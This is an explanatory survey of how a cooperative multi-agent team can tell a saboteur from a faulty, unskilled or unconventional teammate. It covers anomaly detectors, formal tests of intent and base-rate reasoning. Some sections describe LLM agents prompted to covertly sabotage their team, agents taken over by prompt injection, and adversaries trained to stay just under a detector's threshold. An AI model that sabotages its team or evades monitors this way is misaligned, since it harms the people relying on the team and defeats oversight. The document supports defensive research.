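# Telling malicious teammates apart from faulty, incompetent or unconventional ones

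## Four causes of a teammate's harmful behaviour

In a cooperative team, several agents work towards one goal and succeed or fail together. The agents may be robots, programs that learned by trial and error, assistants built on large language models, or people. Sometimes one member keeps hurting the team's results, and the others have to work out why. That member may be a saboteur, or it may have a broken sensor, too little skill for the job, or a habit that worked well with former partners but misleads its current ones. These causes are hard to tell apart because the same record of behaviour can fit all four. Researchers in machine learning, robotics and computer security have each studied part of this problem, often under different names.

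Suppose four robots, A to D, carry parcels through a warehouse. Each scans the aisles near it with a laser and tells the others by radio which are clear or blocked. Robot D keeps reporting clear aisles as blocked, so the other three take detours and deliveries fall behind. Dust on D's scanner may be producing echoes from obstacles that are not there. The scanner may work, but D's mapping software may be so crude that it marks a whole aisle as blocked when a pallet sticks out a little. D may have come from a warehouse where "blocked" meant "reserved", and may still be using the signal correctly in that sense. Or somebody may have programmed D, or broken into it, to make deliveries fail. In all four cases, the other robots receive the same message, that a clear aisle is blocked.

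### What the members share and what each can see

The standard mathematical model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), which *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) uses to define the cooperative problem. The world has a true state (the position of every robot, parcel and pallet) that no member sees in full. At each step, all members act at once, each relying on its own observations so far. The state then changes, each member gets a new partial observation, and the team receives a single number, the joint reward. The team's objective is to maximise the total reward over time. In the warehouse, the reward might be one point for each parcel that arrives on time.

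Two features of the model make blame difficult to assign. The reward depends on the state and on all the members' actions together, so a bad hour does not identify the robot that caused it. Each member also follows its own policy, a rule that maps its history of observations to an action. D may have passed aisle 7 a minute before B did and seen a spill that someone then cleaned up. An action by D that looks absurd to B can therefore be the right one given what D has observed.

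Teammates that trained together have some idea what to expect of each other, but ad hoc teammates meet without any prior training or agreement. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) characterises the ad hoc problem by three assumptions: the agent had no chance to coordinate beforehand, it cannot change its partners' policies, and everyone has a common objective. Partners may also have private goals that do not conflict with the common one. The survey gives the example of a footballer who dribbles forward because he sees a chance to score, although his team values passing. He may seem to be playing against the team even though he is helping it.

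Assuming that teammates share a common objective rules out saboteurs by definition. Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly (2022) objected to this assumption in *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries*, and knew of only one earlier work on ad hoc teams that had dropped it. They argued that an adversary might secretly control one of the partners, and that an agent may have to act differently with an adversary than with a low-skilled partner.

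### Deviation, the detector and the anomaly score

A detector is a procedure by which one member, the observer, labels another member's behaviour normal or abnormal. *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2023) defines it as a function that takes only the observer's own observations and the other agent's actions up to the present, and returns 0 for normal or 1 for abnormal. If B is observing D, B's detector has no access to D's scanner readings, internal calculations or goal. An attacker might corrupt D's observations or seize its controls directly, and the paper treats the two alike because B can detect either one only through D's actions.

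Their detector works in two steps. Once training has fixed the agents' policies, a neural network learns to predict, from B's observations, how probable each of D's possible actions is. The gap between what this model of a normal teammate predicts and what D then does is the deviation. To turn the deviation into a number, the detector divides the probability of D's actual action by the probability of the most likely action, takes the logarithm, and averages over the last *w* steps:

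score = (1/*w*) × sum of log [ p(action taken) / p(most likely action) ]

Kazari and colleagues' normality score is 0 if D always takes the most expected action, and it falls as D's actions become less expected. B flags D when the score drops below a preset threshold. An anomaly score is the same quantity with the sign reversed, so a higher number means less expected behaviour.

In this example with invented numbers, a radio report counts as an action. B has just driven down ten aisles and found them clear, so its network gives a probability of 0.9 to D reporting "clear" and 0.1 to "blocked". Each "clear" adds log(0.9/0.9), which is 0, and each "blocked" adds log(0.1/0.9), about −2.2. If D calls six of the ten aisles blocked, its score, averaged over the ten reports, is −1.32, while a teammate that behaves as predicted would average about −0.22. D's score is below the threshold of −1, so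 B flags it. For an aisle that B knows nothing about, the network might give 0.5 to each report, and then either one adds 0. Dividing by the probability of the most likely action makes surprises count for less when the prediction was uncertain.

Other detectors use different data. *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2025) covers continuously varying actions, such as D's speed and steering angle. The observer must see these actions or infer them from D's changing position. The network predicts an average and a spread for the actions, and the detector keeps a running total of departures from the expected score. The total counts departures in both directions, so an agent that matched the predictions suspiciously well could also trigger the detector. In *Malicious Agent Detection for Robust Multi-Agent Collaborative Perception*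 (2023), an agent compares its own perception data with the data each partner shares, without access to the true positions of objects. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) describes a detector for language-model agents. It averages their internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it works, over normal runs and flags any agent whose activations are too far from that average.

All of these output a distance from normal. Given the same ten reports, D scores −1.32 whether the cause is a dusty scanner or a saboteur at the controls.

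### Two questions that separate the causes

Does the agent share the team objective? And what stands between that objective and its actions? The answers give four kinds of harmful teammate.

| Cause | Shares the team objective? | What stands between the objective and the actions | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty teammate | Yes | Broken sensors, actuators or software | Repair |
| Unskilled teammate | Yes | Worse choices than a competent member would make, though everything works as built | Training |
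| Unconventional teammate | Yes | Signals or habits that the others do not share | Agreement on signals |
| Malicious teammate (saboteur) | No | The agent's behaviour is chosen because it lowers the team objective | Removal |

Whether D is faulty or unskilled depends on what counts as its proper working state. If a technician restores a faulty D to its factory condition, the false reports stop. An unskilled D would keep making them, because its crude mapping software was installed at the factory. A convention is an arbitrary rule for signalling or acting that works only if the partners share it, so an unconventional D would do well with three partners from its old warehouse, without repairs or a better map.

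A saboteur acts as it does because the action harms the team, and formal definitions of intent try to make that "because" exact. A robot that grabs the easy parcels to raise its own tally also does not share the team's objective, but it harms the team only as a by-product, so on the definition used here it is selfish rather than a saboteur.

A compromised teammate, a formerly cooperative member that an outsider now controls or misleads, is harder to classify. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) distinguishes agents that are hostile when they join from benign ones that an attacker takes over later, for instance by prompt injection (planting instructions in text that a language model reads). If the attacker has taken over D's controls, D now counts as malicious. If the attacker only feeds false readings to D's scanner, D's own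 policy still serves the team, and D looks like a faulty robot on the two questions above, even though an outsider is acting maliciously. The same paper describes attackers that get a benign agent to do the harm for them, which defeats simple methods of tracing who did what, so the robot that sends a false report may not be the one to blame even when someone is sabotaging the warehouse.

### How existing classifications divide the field

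The best-developed classification of harmful teammates that bears on detection comes from Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation*. A cooperative agent, in their definition, uses the same functions as its partners for encoding messages, combining them and choosing actions. Any other agent is non-cooperative, and they study the ones that mislead the rest, "intentionally or otherwise". They distinguish four types:

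- *Faulty*: the agent's messages do not serve any goal.
- *Naive*: training has shaped the messages to manipulate the others, without regard to any detector.
- *Cautious*: training allowed for some unknown detector, so the agent keeps its manipulation within the range of normal messages.
- *Omniscient*: training ran against the actual detector, and the agent is as manipulative as it can be without getting caught.

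To compare them, Mitchell and colleagues had six agents judge whether a small photograph showed an aeroplane or a car. Each agent saw a 9-by-9-pixel patch and exchanged messages with the others. With no defence, the cooperative agents were right 75.0% of the time when all six cooperated and 74.2% when one of the six was faulty. One naive adversary reduced their accuracy to 50.2%, about chance, and one cautious adversary reduced it to 54.9%. The researchers then added a filter that weights each message by the probability that it is truthful, given what the neighbours report. The filter raised accuracy to 75.2% against the naive adversary and 73.5% against the cautious one, but only to 63.5% against the omniscient one.

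I would not read much into the mildness of the faulty agent, which reflects one kind of fault in one task.

 

Each false report from D's dusty scanner sends three robots on a detour, so the scanner could easily do the warehouse more harm than a half-hearted saboteur would.

The scale measures how much an adversary's training took account of the defence, which is useful for grading saboteurs but of little use for describing honest members. An unskilled agent is not *Faulty* in this sense, because its behaviour serves the team's goal, and it is none of the other three types, because nobody trained it to manipulate. An unconventional agent counts as non-cooperative as soon as it encodes its honest messages differently, but it doesn't fit any of the four types either. The filter also has no category for honest errors. It uses three hypotheses about each message (truth, plausible lie and implausible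 lie), so it has to classify a false echo from a dusty scanner as one of the lies.

Papers on language-model agents divide these causes differently. Computer scientists call a component Byzantine if it may depart from correct behaviour in arbitrary ways. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) splits Byzantine agents into adversarial and faulty ones, and counts limited capability as a fault, so it groups incompetent agents with broken ones. It also treats errors and manipulation as indistinguishable to the other agents. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) has "faulty" in its title, but one of its prompts warns of a "vicious agent" that produces errors deliberately. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* assumes that every benign agent is honest and follows the protocol,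 which rules out innocent causes of harm.

An attack can also look like a fault. Kazari and colleagues tested their 2025 detector on four attacks. In one of them, the adversary picks every action at random, and a robot with a failed controller might leave much the same record. A good detection rate against "malicious" or "faulty" agents therefore means little unless the reader knows what the test agents did and what the detector had to distinguish them from.

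### Why the cause matters

Each cause calls for a different remedy, and the wrong one can be worse than none. In their 2023 paper, Kazari and colleagues say that a team that detects an attack can promptly evict the agent, or the other members can adjust their own policies. Their 2025 paper adds replacing the agent. If the warehouse evicts D because of a dusty scanner, it loses a quarter of its fleet when cleaning the scanner would have fixed the problem. Cleaning a saboteur's scanner changes nothing. Explaining the team's signals to a saboteur may even help it, if the explanation covers how the others check reports. In the photograph test, the omniscient adversary did the most damage despite the filter because it had been trained using the filter.

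False alarms are a practical problem even when nobody suspects malice. *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (2011) studies agents that infer their teammates' plans from observed actions. These inferences are uncertain because two plans can call for the same actions. One of the paper's methods assumes that teammates are following the least coherent plans that fit the observations. In eight variants of one example, it caught all six real teamwork failures but also reported two that had not happened. The paper warns that processing many false alarms may take considerable resources.

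Indiscriminate suspicion also harms a team. Mitchell and colleagues measured this in a second experiment, in which six agents had to visit every free cell of a grid as quickly as possible. One defence replaced the sum of the neighbours' messages with their median, which suppresses unusual messages whoever sends them. In a team with no bad members, this cut the area covered to about 71% of normal, only slightly better than having no communication. The filter that weighted each message by its probability of being truthful barely reduced an honest team's coverage.

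The bad member in that experiment was selfish but was not trying to make the team fail. Without a defence, the team covered 64% of what a fully cooperative team would have covered. With the probability filter, it covered 92%. The researchers attributed the remaining loss to the selfish agent's poor coverage of the grid, not to its messages. Two causes can therefore be present in one agent, and filtering out its misleading messages still leaves the team with a weak member.

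## What makes harm deliberate

Calling robot D a saboteur is a claim about why it sends false reports. Computer scientists have tried to define this kind of reason exactly by asking what an agent would have done if its action had made no difference to the outcome.

### The counterfactual test

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the rough rule that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected whether the outcome occurred. To turn this rule into a calculation, they use a causal model (equations for how each event depends on others), the probabilities the agent assigns to possible situations, and a utility function (a number for how much the agent values each state of the world). They assume that the agent picks the action with the highest expected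 utility. They then suppose that the outcome would occur whatever the agent did, and check whether some other action would be at least as good as the one it chose. If so, the outcome was the reason for the original choice.

In one example, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is about to have lunch with Sibella. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would not plant the bomb. If Sibella were going to die anyway, he still would. Louis therefore intends Rufus's death, and Sibella's is a side effect. This rough test fails if Louis wants both of them dead and either death would be reason enough to plant the bomb, because guaranteeing just one would not stop him. Under the full definition, Louis therefore intends every outcome in the smallest set that would remove his reason for acting if all of them were guaranteed.

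Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also required an intended outcome to be the best one that the agent thought possible. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, object to this with the example of a video recommender that earns reward when people watch. The best outcome for the recommender is that the user falls asleep with the app running. Under the older definition, the recommender intends that outcome, which it cannot influence, and does not intend the viewing that its choice of videos brings about. In Ward and colleagues' version, an agent can intend only what it believes its own decision causes. Their central condition compares the policy the agent chose with an alternative it could have chosen:

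expected utility of the chosen policy ≤ expected utility of the alternative, with the outcome guaranteed

"Guaranteed" here means fixed at whatever the chosen policy would have produced. The set of guaranteed outcomes must again be as small as possible, which excludes side effects.

### Robot D under the test

Suppose that D is a saboteur. It values each late parcel at 10 and each false report at −1, because a false report risks exposure (the numbers are invented). Aisle 7 is clear, D calls it blocked, and one parcel arrives late. The false report is worth 10 − 1 = 9 to D, and a true one would have been worth 0. Now suppose that a jammed loading door will make the parcel late whatever D reports. A true report is then worth 10 and a false one is still worth 9, so D would tell the truth. D therefore lied in the first case in order to make the parcel late.

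The detour also drained C's battery. If the battery would have run flat anyway, the false report would still have been worth 9 to D and a true one 0. D would still have lied, so the flat battery is a side effect.

An honest D with a dusty scanner values each parcel that arrives on time at 10. It believes that aisle 7 is blocked and expects its warning to get the parcel there on time, so the warning is worth 10 to it. If the parcel were guaranteed to be late, any other report would be worth 0, so the condition fails and D did not intend the delay. The same is true of a D with a crude map and a D that uses "blocked" to mean "reserved", since both expect their reports to help.

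The test depends on the agent's beliefs, so it applies to single acts as well as to whole agents. Both papers discuss a man who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car in his agitation, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead but did not intend this death. Similarly, a saboteur with a dusty scanner could cause some delays on purpose and others by mistake.

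B does not know D's beliefs or utilities, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural definition. It requires only that the agent change its policy when somebody holds the outcome fixed in the real environment.

### Aim, foresight and carelessness

Criminal law has long graded the states of mind behind a harmful act. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that many US states have adapted, distinguishes four levels. The robot examples below are invented.

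| Level | State of mind | Robot D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purposely | Causing the result is the actor's conscious object | Calls aisle 7 blocked to make parcels late |
| Knowingly | The actor is aware that the result is practically certain | Calls aisle 7 blocked to keep it for itself, knowing that B will be late |
| Recklessly | The actor consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Sees that its readings keep clashing with B's, and goes on broadcasting them |
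| Negligently | The actor should be aware of such a risk | Never runs the scanner check that any competent robot would run |

The counterfactual test identifies the first level. English law also recognises "oblique" intent, which covers side effects that the actor foresaw as virtually certain. The standard example is an owner who bombs his own plane for the insurance money and says he had nothing against the passengers. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, he did not intend their deaths. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) adds a rule under which an agent obliquely intends a side effect if its probability exceeds a threshold, either overall or given that the agent achieves its aim. The second condition covers a bomb with only a 1.5% chance of going off, because the passengers will probably live, but they will have died in every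 case where the owner collects the money.

Ashton's rule does not mention the agent's utilities, so an observer has to estimate only what the agent expected to happen. That makes it easier to apply than a test of aim, but it would be a poor test for saboteurs, because an agent can foresee harm and still serve the team. For example, a robot might knowingly delay one parcel so that three others arrive on time. The agent may also have had no expectations to estimate, since some learning methods produce policies that act without explicitly predicting the results of their actions, as Ashton (2021) points out in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*.

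Carelessness can deserve blame without any intention to harm. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blame using the probabilities the agent should have assigned, which may differ from those it did assign. In their example, a doctor prescribes a drug in good faith, having been too lazy to read the warning about heart patients. A reckless or negligent D may need stricter maintenance rules, but a team that evicts it as a saboteur has wrongly attributed intent to it.

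### Borderline cases

Suppose D runs on a language model, and an attacker adds a line to the warehouse's notices saying that aisle 7 is closed for cleaning. D passes this on, expecting to help. Only the attacker intends the harm. Ashton explains that criminal law deals with such cases through the doctrine of innocent agency, under which a person who uses someone else as an unwitting tool is guilty of the crime.

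The verdict changes if the planted text gives D a new goal, such as making parcels late. Ward and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, kept hinting when the user said "apple", and stopped when the user mentioned a banana. By their test, a prompt is enough to give a model an intention. Under the *Model Penal Code*, conduct that results from hypnotic suggestion is not voluntary, and one could excuse D from blame on similar grounds. But the team still has a saboteur while the planted goal is in force, even if deleting one line of text would remove that goal.

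A free rider presents a different difficulty because it may well foresee harm that it doesn't intend. Suppose D skips its scans to save its battery and reports every aisle as blocked to be safe. D would still skip the scans if the parcels were going to be late anyway, but would do them if its battery were going to stay full. It intends to save energy, and the delays are a side effect.

This result depends on which alternatives are compared. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man can save two people and ruin his new shoes, save one person and keep them clean, or do nothing. He saves one person. If his choice is compared only with doing nothing, keeping his shoes clean does not count as one of his reasons, because doing nothing would also have kept them clean. It does count once the comparison includes saving both people. Similarly, an observer can expose a free rider only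 by comparing it with a teammate that does the work.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the cost of doing better reduce the blame:

degree of blame = increase in the probability of harm × (*N* − extra cost of the better action) / *N*

*N* is a number larger than any of the costs, and a larger *N* makes effort less of an excuse. If skipping the scans raises the chance of a late parcel by 0.5, and scanning has a cost of 4 with *N* set at 10, D's degree of blame is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The formula can be too lenient on members of a group. If each member of a fishing fleet has good reason to expect the others to overfish, each bears little blame for the collapse of the stock, even though the fleet as a whole bears nearly all the blame.

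Proxy-seekers pursue something that correlated with the goal during training. In a well-known experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin, the coin always lay at the far right of the level while the agent was learning. When researchers later put the coin directly in front of the agent, it carried on to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for the agent's policy. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, did change course. A delivery robot with a similarly flawed proxy would hurt the team whenever the proxy diverged from the goal, without aiming to.

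A proxy-seeker is harder to classify when the harm is a useful step towards its goal. Suppose training rewarded D for arriving before the others, and D calls aisle 7 blocked to slow B down. The causal definitions and the law both count the means to an intended end as intended, so D intends B's delay. Ashton cites an English case in which a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption, and the court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official. Whether D also intends the team's loss depends on how we draw the causal model. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found this in a version of the trolley problem where a runaway trolley will kill five people unless it hits one man first. Whoever diverts the trolley intends only the collision if the model treats the collision and the man's death as separate events, but intends the death if the model treats them as one event. In the warehouse, a robot that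 looks for ways to slow B down will keep reducing the number of parcels the team delivers. B's delay and the team's loss are so closely tied that it seems right to treat them as one event and call D a saboteur.

In many experiments the saboteur is a language model playing a role. In *Who's the Mole?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built teams from copies of one model and used prompts to make a member covertly lower the team's accuracy or waste its time. One of these agents posed as a meticulous colleague who kept insisting on further checks. The experiment is meant to improve defences, so the agent is helping in a wider sense, but it does so by aiming at the team's failure, much as the man in the English case aimed at corrupting the mayor. It therefore counts as malicious with respect to the team's task, even without ill will.

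### Intent without a mind

Researchers also train policies by trial and error to minimise the team's reward. Such a policy may be a small network that turns sensor readings into steering commands, and few people would say it has a mind. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that present AI agents do not have intentions in the way humans do. They would hold the people who build and use such systems to objective standards such as reasonable care. Where the law requires intention, they would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. This presumption may suit a court, which has to make somebody liable, but it would not help B. A robot with a known scanner fault also does foreseeable harm, so B would have to class it as a saboteur.

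*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, so several combinations of the two can explain the same behaviour. In pure conversation there is also little difference between acting and speaking, and an observer who catches a model in a contradiction may not know which statement reflects its belief. Teams are a somewhat better setting because an observer can usually compare what members do with what they say.

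The best reply to both objections is that a detector only has to establish whether the teammate's behaviour depends on what lowers the team's reward, not whether the teammate has a mind. Ward and colleagues describe a spy who sends enemy submarines towards a minefield, whether it lies to the east or the west. A network trained to minimise the warehouse's reward would similarly report clear aisles as blocked and blocked aisles as clear. A dusty scanner, by contrast, adds false obstacles whether or not they lower the team's reward. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) grades such evidence with an "intention quotient", calculated for a policy and a possible goal. Values near 1 indicate strong evidence that the policy is working towards that goal. When there is too little recorded behaviour to judge, the method generates counterfactual runs.

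Intent can also lie in the design. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) counts an outcome as intentional if the algorithm was structured to cause it. This definition helps classify the adversary in Kazari and colleagues' tests that picks every action at random. The behavioural test finds no intent in the adversary because its actions don't respond to anything, but somebody who installed it to wreck the team's work did intend harm.

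The behavioural test can go wrong when the intervention changes more than the outcome. Ward and colleagues report that GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." The added sentence may have led the model to identify the text as instructions for making an explosive, or shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. The refusal therefore doesn't establish that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make C-4, as a naive reading of the test would imply.

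A more serious limit for teams is that Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural definition agrees with the belief-based one only under two conditions. The agent must choose the best policy under every change to its environment, and it must depart from its default only for a strict gain. Faulty and unskilled teammates often fail the first condition. Suppose the loading door jams and every robot learns that today's parcels will be late. The saboteur stops sending false reports because they no longer achieve anything. An honest D with a dusty scanner may stop sending warnings for the same reason. But a saboteur that loses nothing by lying might carry on. A change in D's behaviour would show that its reports were related to punctuality, but B would still need to find out whether D had been trying to delay the parcels or get them there on time.

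## Why unusual behaviour does not reveal intent

Robot B cannot observe what D believes or wants. It has a record of D's actions and a model of how a normal teammate would have acted. When the two disagree, it is tempting to argue like this:

1. A cooperative teammate would act as B's model predicts.
2. D does not act as the model predicts.
3. So D is not cooperative.
4. A teammate that is not cooperative is hostile, so D is hostile.

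The main mistake in inferring hostility from unexpected behaviour is assuming that a cooperative teammate would act as predicted. It is also a mistake to treat every uncooperative teammate as hostile. A selfish robot that grabs the easy parcels, for example, neglects the team objective without working against it.

### What the prediction takes for granted

Suppose B's model predicts that D will report aisle 7 as clear. This prediction assumes that D has good intentions, that its scanner works, that its mapping software can tell a clear aisle from one where a pallet sticks out, and that D and B mean the same thing by "blocked". It also assumes that B's own information is right, but D may have seen a spill that B missed. If D reports the aisle as blocked, at least one of these assumptions is false, but B cannot tell which from the report.

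One defence in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* gives the checking agent no way to report an honest mistake. Its prompt warns of a "vicious agent" and tells the checking agent to reply "unsafe" if a message contains deliberate errors and "safe" if it contains no errors. The checking agent therefore has to let an honest mistake pass or treat it as deliberate.

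Predictable behaviour doesn't prove goodwill either. If a saboteur lies only about aisles that B knows nothing about, it never deviates on Kazari and colleagues' score. Another saboteur might report honestly for months, then lie once on the day of an urgent delivery.

Even an observer who knows an agent's goal cannot always tell from its past behaviour what it will do next. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, and has learned exactly how well each works in ordinary patients. The paper describes two sets of beliefs the AI might hold about how treatment, blood pressure and outcome are connected, both of which fit every observation so far. The AI then meets patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Under the first set of beliefs, A works for 20%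 of these patients and B for 80%, so the AI would choose B. Under the second, A works for 80% and B for 40%, so it would choose A. An observer who had only watched it treat ordinary patients could not have known which it would choose.

Bellot and colleagues also prove that an observer cannot infer from behaviour alone how harmful an AI believes its decisions to be, which is close to what B needs to know about D. Observers can sometimes rule out an action in a new situation, more easily if similar conditions were common in the record.

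### How much a flag should raise suspicion

Deviation is still evidence, and we can use Bayes' rule to weigh it. The invented numbers below describe 1,000 robots that might join the team. An ordinary robot is cooperative, competent and in working order, and it follows the team's conventions.

| Cause | Share of robots | Chance of a flag | Flagged robots | Share of flagged robots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
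| Malicious | 1% | 0.9 | 9 | 6% |
| Faulty | 4% | 0.9 | 36 | 24% |
| Unskilled | 10% | 0.5 | 50 | 33% |
| Unconventional | 5% | 0.8 | 40 | 26% |
| Ordinary | 80% | 0.02 | 16 | 11% |

The detector flags 151 robots, and 9 of them are saboteurs:

P(malicious | flagged) = (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.80 × 0.02) = 0.009 / 0.151 ≈ 6%

The flag makes sabotage six times as probable as before, but there is still a 94% chance that the robot is innocent. This is because the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the evidence is under one cause as under another, depends on which causes are compared. A flag is 45 times as probable for a saboteur as for an ordinary robot (0.9 / 0.02). It is only 1.8 times as probable for a saboteur as for an unskilled robot, and equally probable for a saboteur and a faulty robot.

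Computer security researchers faced a simpler version of this problem when they tried to detect hackers among the users of a network. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson showed that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is the factor that limits such a detector. If 1% of the robots were saboteurs and the rest were ordinary, a flag would mean sabotage 31% of the time, and reducing false alarms would push that figure towards 100%. When robots that deviate for innocent reasons are included, a detector that never flagged an ordinary robot would only raise the figure from 6% to 6.7%. It would still flag 126 innocent robots, and it would be working properly in doing so, because they really do deviate.

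The result depends heavily on how common saboteurs are. If the other causes stay in the same proportions, the probability that a flagged robot is malicious is 0.6% when one robot in a thousand is a saboteur, 25% when one in twenty is, and 41% when one in ten is. Saboteurs must make up about 14% of the robots before a flagged robot is more likely than not to be one. In an experiment that plants one saboteur in every team of four, 68% of flagged robots are saboteurs. A detector that looks dependable in such an experiment could flag mostly innocent robots in a real warehouse if saboteurs are rarer there.

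The 6% also depends on how common each innocent cause is. Suppose two teams each have 1% saboteurs. In the first, the robots are strangers to each other, so 40% follow unfamiliar conventions and only 45% are ordinary, and the figure falls to 2%. The second team is well maintained and trained together, with 1% faulty members, 1% unskilled and none unconventional, and the figure rises to 21%.

If flags are independent given their cause, ten in a row raise the probability of sabotage to only 15%. More flags cannot raise it above 20%, because faulty robots are four times as common as saboteurs and trigger the detector just as often.

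These figures depend on saboteurs being conspicuous. If they behaved so normally that the detector flagged only 2% of them, a flagged robot would have a 0.14% chance of being malicious, down from the original 1%, so the flag would be evidence of innocence.

None of this justifies ignoring flags. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is costly when hackers are rare, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless.

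### Missed failures and false alarms

*Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (Gal Kaminka and Milind Tambe, 2000) describes failures among simulated helicopter pilots in a virtual battlefield, none of whom was a saboteur. In one run, three pilots were to fly to a way-point, where two attackers would land while a scout went ahead to look for the enemy. One attacker's sensor missed the way-point, and the attacker flew on with the scout. In another run, an attacker missed a radio message and stayed behind indefinitely. Human observers usually noticed such failures quickly, without knowing exactly what had happened.

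Kaminka and Tambe wanted the pilots to notice these failures from each other's actions, even though one action can fit several plans. A scout that flies ahead may be looking for the enemy, or it may have missed the way-point and still be following the route. The program ranked the possible interpretations by coherence, the number of agents divided by the number of different plans. An interpretation that puts three pilots on the same plan scores 3, and one that puts them on three different plans scores 1.

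A monitor that always chose the most coherent interpretation raised no false alarms in eight variants of the way-point example, but it missed two of the six real failures. In both, the attackers agreed with each other and only the scout was on a different plan. A monitor that always chose the least coherent interpretation missed no failures, but only because it raised an alarm every time.

Kaminka and Tambe proved that no fixed rule based on coherence alone can avoid both kinds of error. In the warehouse version of their proof, B is following plan 1, and D's actions look the same under plans 1 and 2. Whichever of the two plans D is following, B has the same two candidate interpretations, that both robots are on plan 1 or that D is on plan 2. A perfect rule would have to report agreement when D is on plan 1 and disagreement when D is on plan 2, but a fixed rule gives the same answer for the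 same input.

Both of their remedies add information. A monitor can consider the most and least coherent interpretations together and investigate only when they conflict, as they did in four of the eight variants. Alternatively, every pilot can monitor the others. The scout caught the two failures that the attacker had missed, because it could use whether the attackers had landed to tell that they were not following its plan.

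Detecting a failure was also easier than explaining it. In one variant of the radio example, the scout correctly noticed that the attackers were not following its plan. But it concluded that headquarters had ordered them to halt, when they were still waiting for the scout's message.

Teams of language models face the same trade-off. Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, had four agents cook soup together in a video game, and in some episodes a hidden prompt made one of them disrupt the work. The other agents were told to point out bottlenecks, and a stronger version of the instructions also told them to identify who was causing the breakdown. When the disruptor left ingredients on out-of-the-way tables, the stronger instructions raised output from 2.7 soups to 4.8. In teams with no disruptor, they cut it from 8.0 to 5.0. The agents mistook ordinary variation for a teammate's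 failure and kept interrupting each other with corrections.

If this were the only kind of disruptor, the stronger instructions would lead to 2.1 more soups when it was present and 3.0 fewer when it was absent. They would raise the average number of soups only if more than about 59% of teams contained one.

### The saboteur and the friend who plans backwards

Observing an agent for longer is not enough to work out its goals. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proved that even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour does not reveal its goals unless the observer assumes something about how the agent plans. This limit applies to inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour.

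They describe an agent as a reward function and a planner. The reward function *R* gives a number to each action in each state of the world. The planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all the agent's skill, errors and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = *p*(*R*). To make the observer's task easier, they assume that it knows what the agent would do in every state. They then ask which pairs (*p*, *R*) could have produced that policy.

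Any reward function could have produced the observed behaviour. For any policy π and any reward function *R*, a planner that ignores its input and always returns π will return π when given *R*, so the planner and *R* together fit the behaviour perfectly. D might want parcels to arrive on time, want them late or not care, and in each case follow a script unrelated to what it wants.

That planner is rather artificial, because it cuts the link between goals and actions. Another construction keeps the link but reverses it. For any planner *p*, let −*p* be the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, so that (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then

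(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(−(−*R*)) = *p*(*R*) = π

Reversing both an agent's planner and its reward leaves its behaviour unchanged. Let *R* be the team objective and *p* a competent planner. A competent saboteur is the pair (*p*, −*R*), and a well-meaning teammate who plans exactly backwards is (−*p*, *R*). Both follow the same policy, because −*p* is defined by (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*).

| | Wants parcels on time (*R*) | Wants parcels late (−*R*) |
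| --- | --- | --- |
| Plans competently (*p*) | Reports truthfully | Reports falsely |
| Plans exactly backwards (−*p*) | Reports falsely | Reports truthfully |

B can check whether the reports are true, but that only narrows the possibilities to two cells of the table. Watching D in more situations would not help, because the policy already covers all of them.

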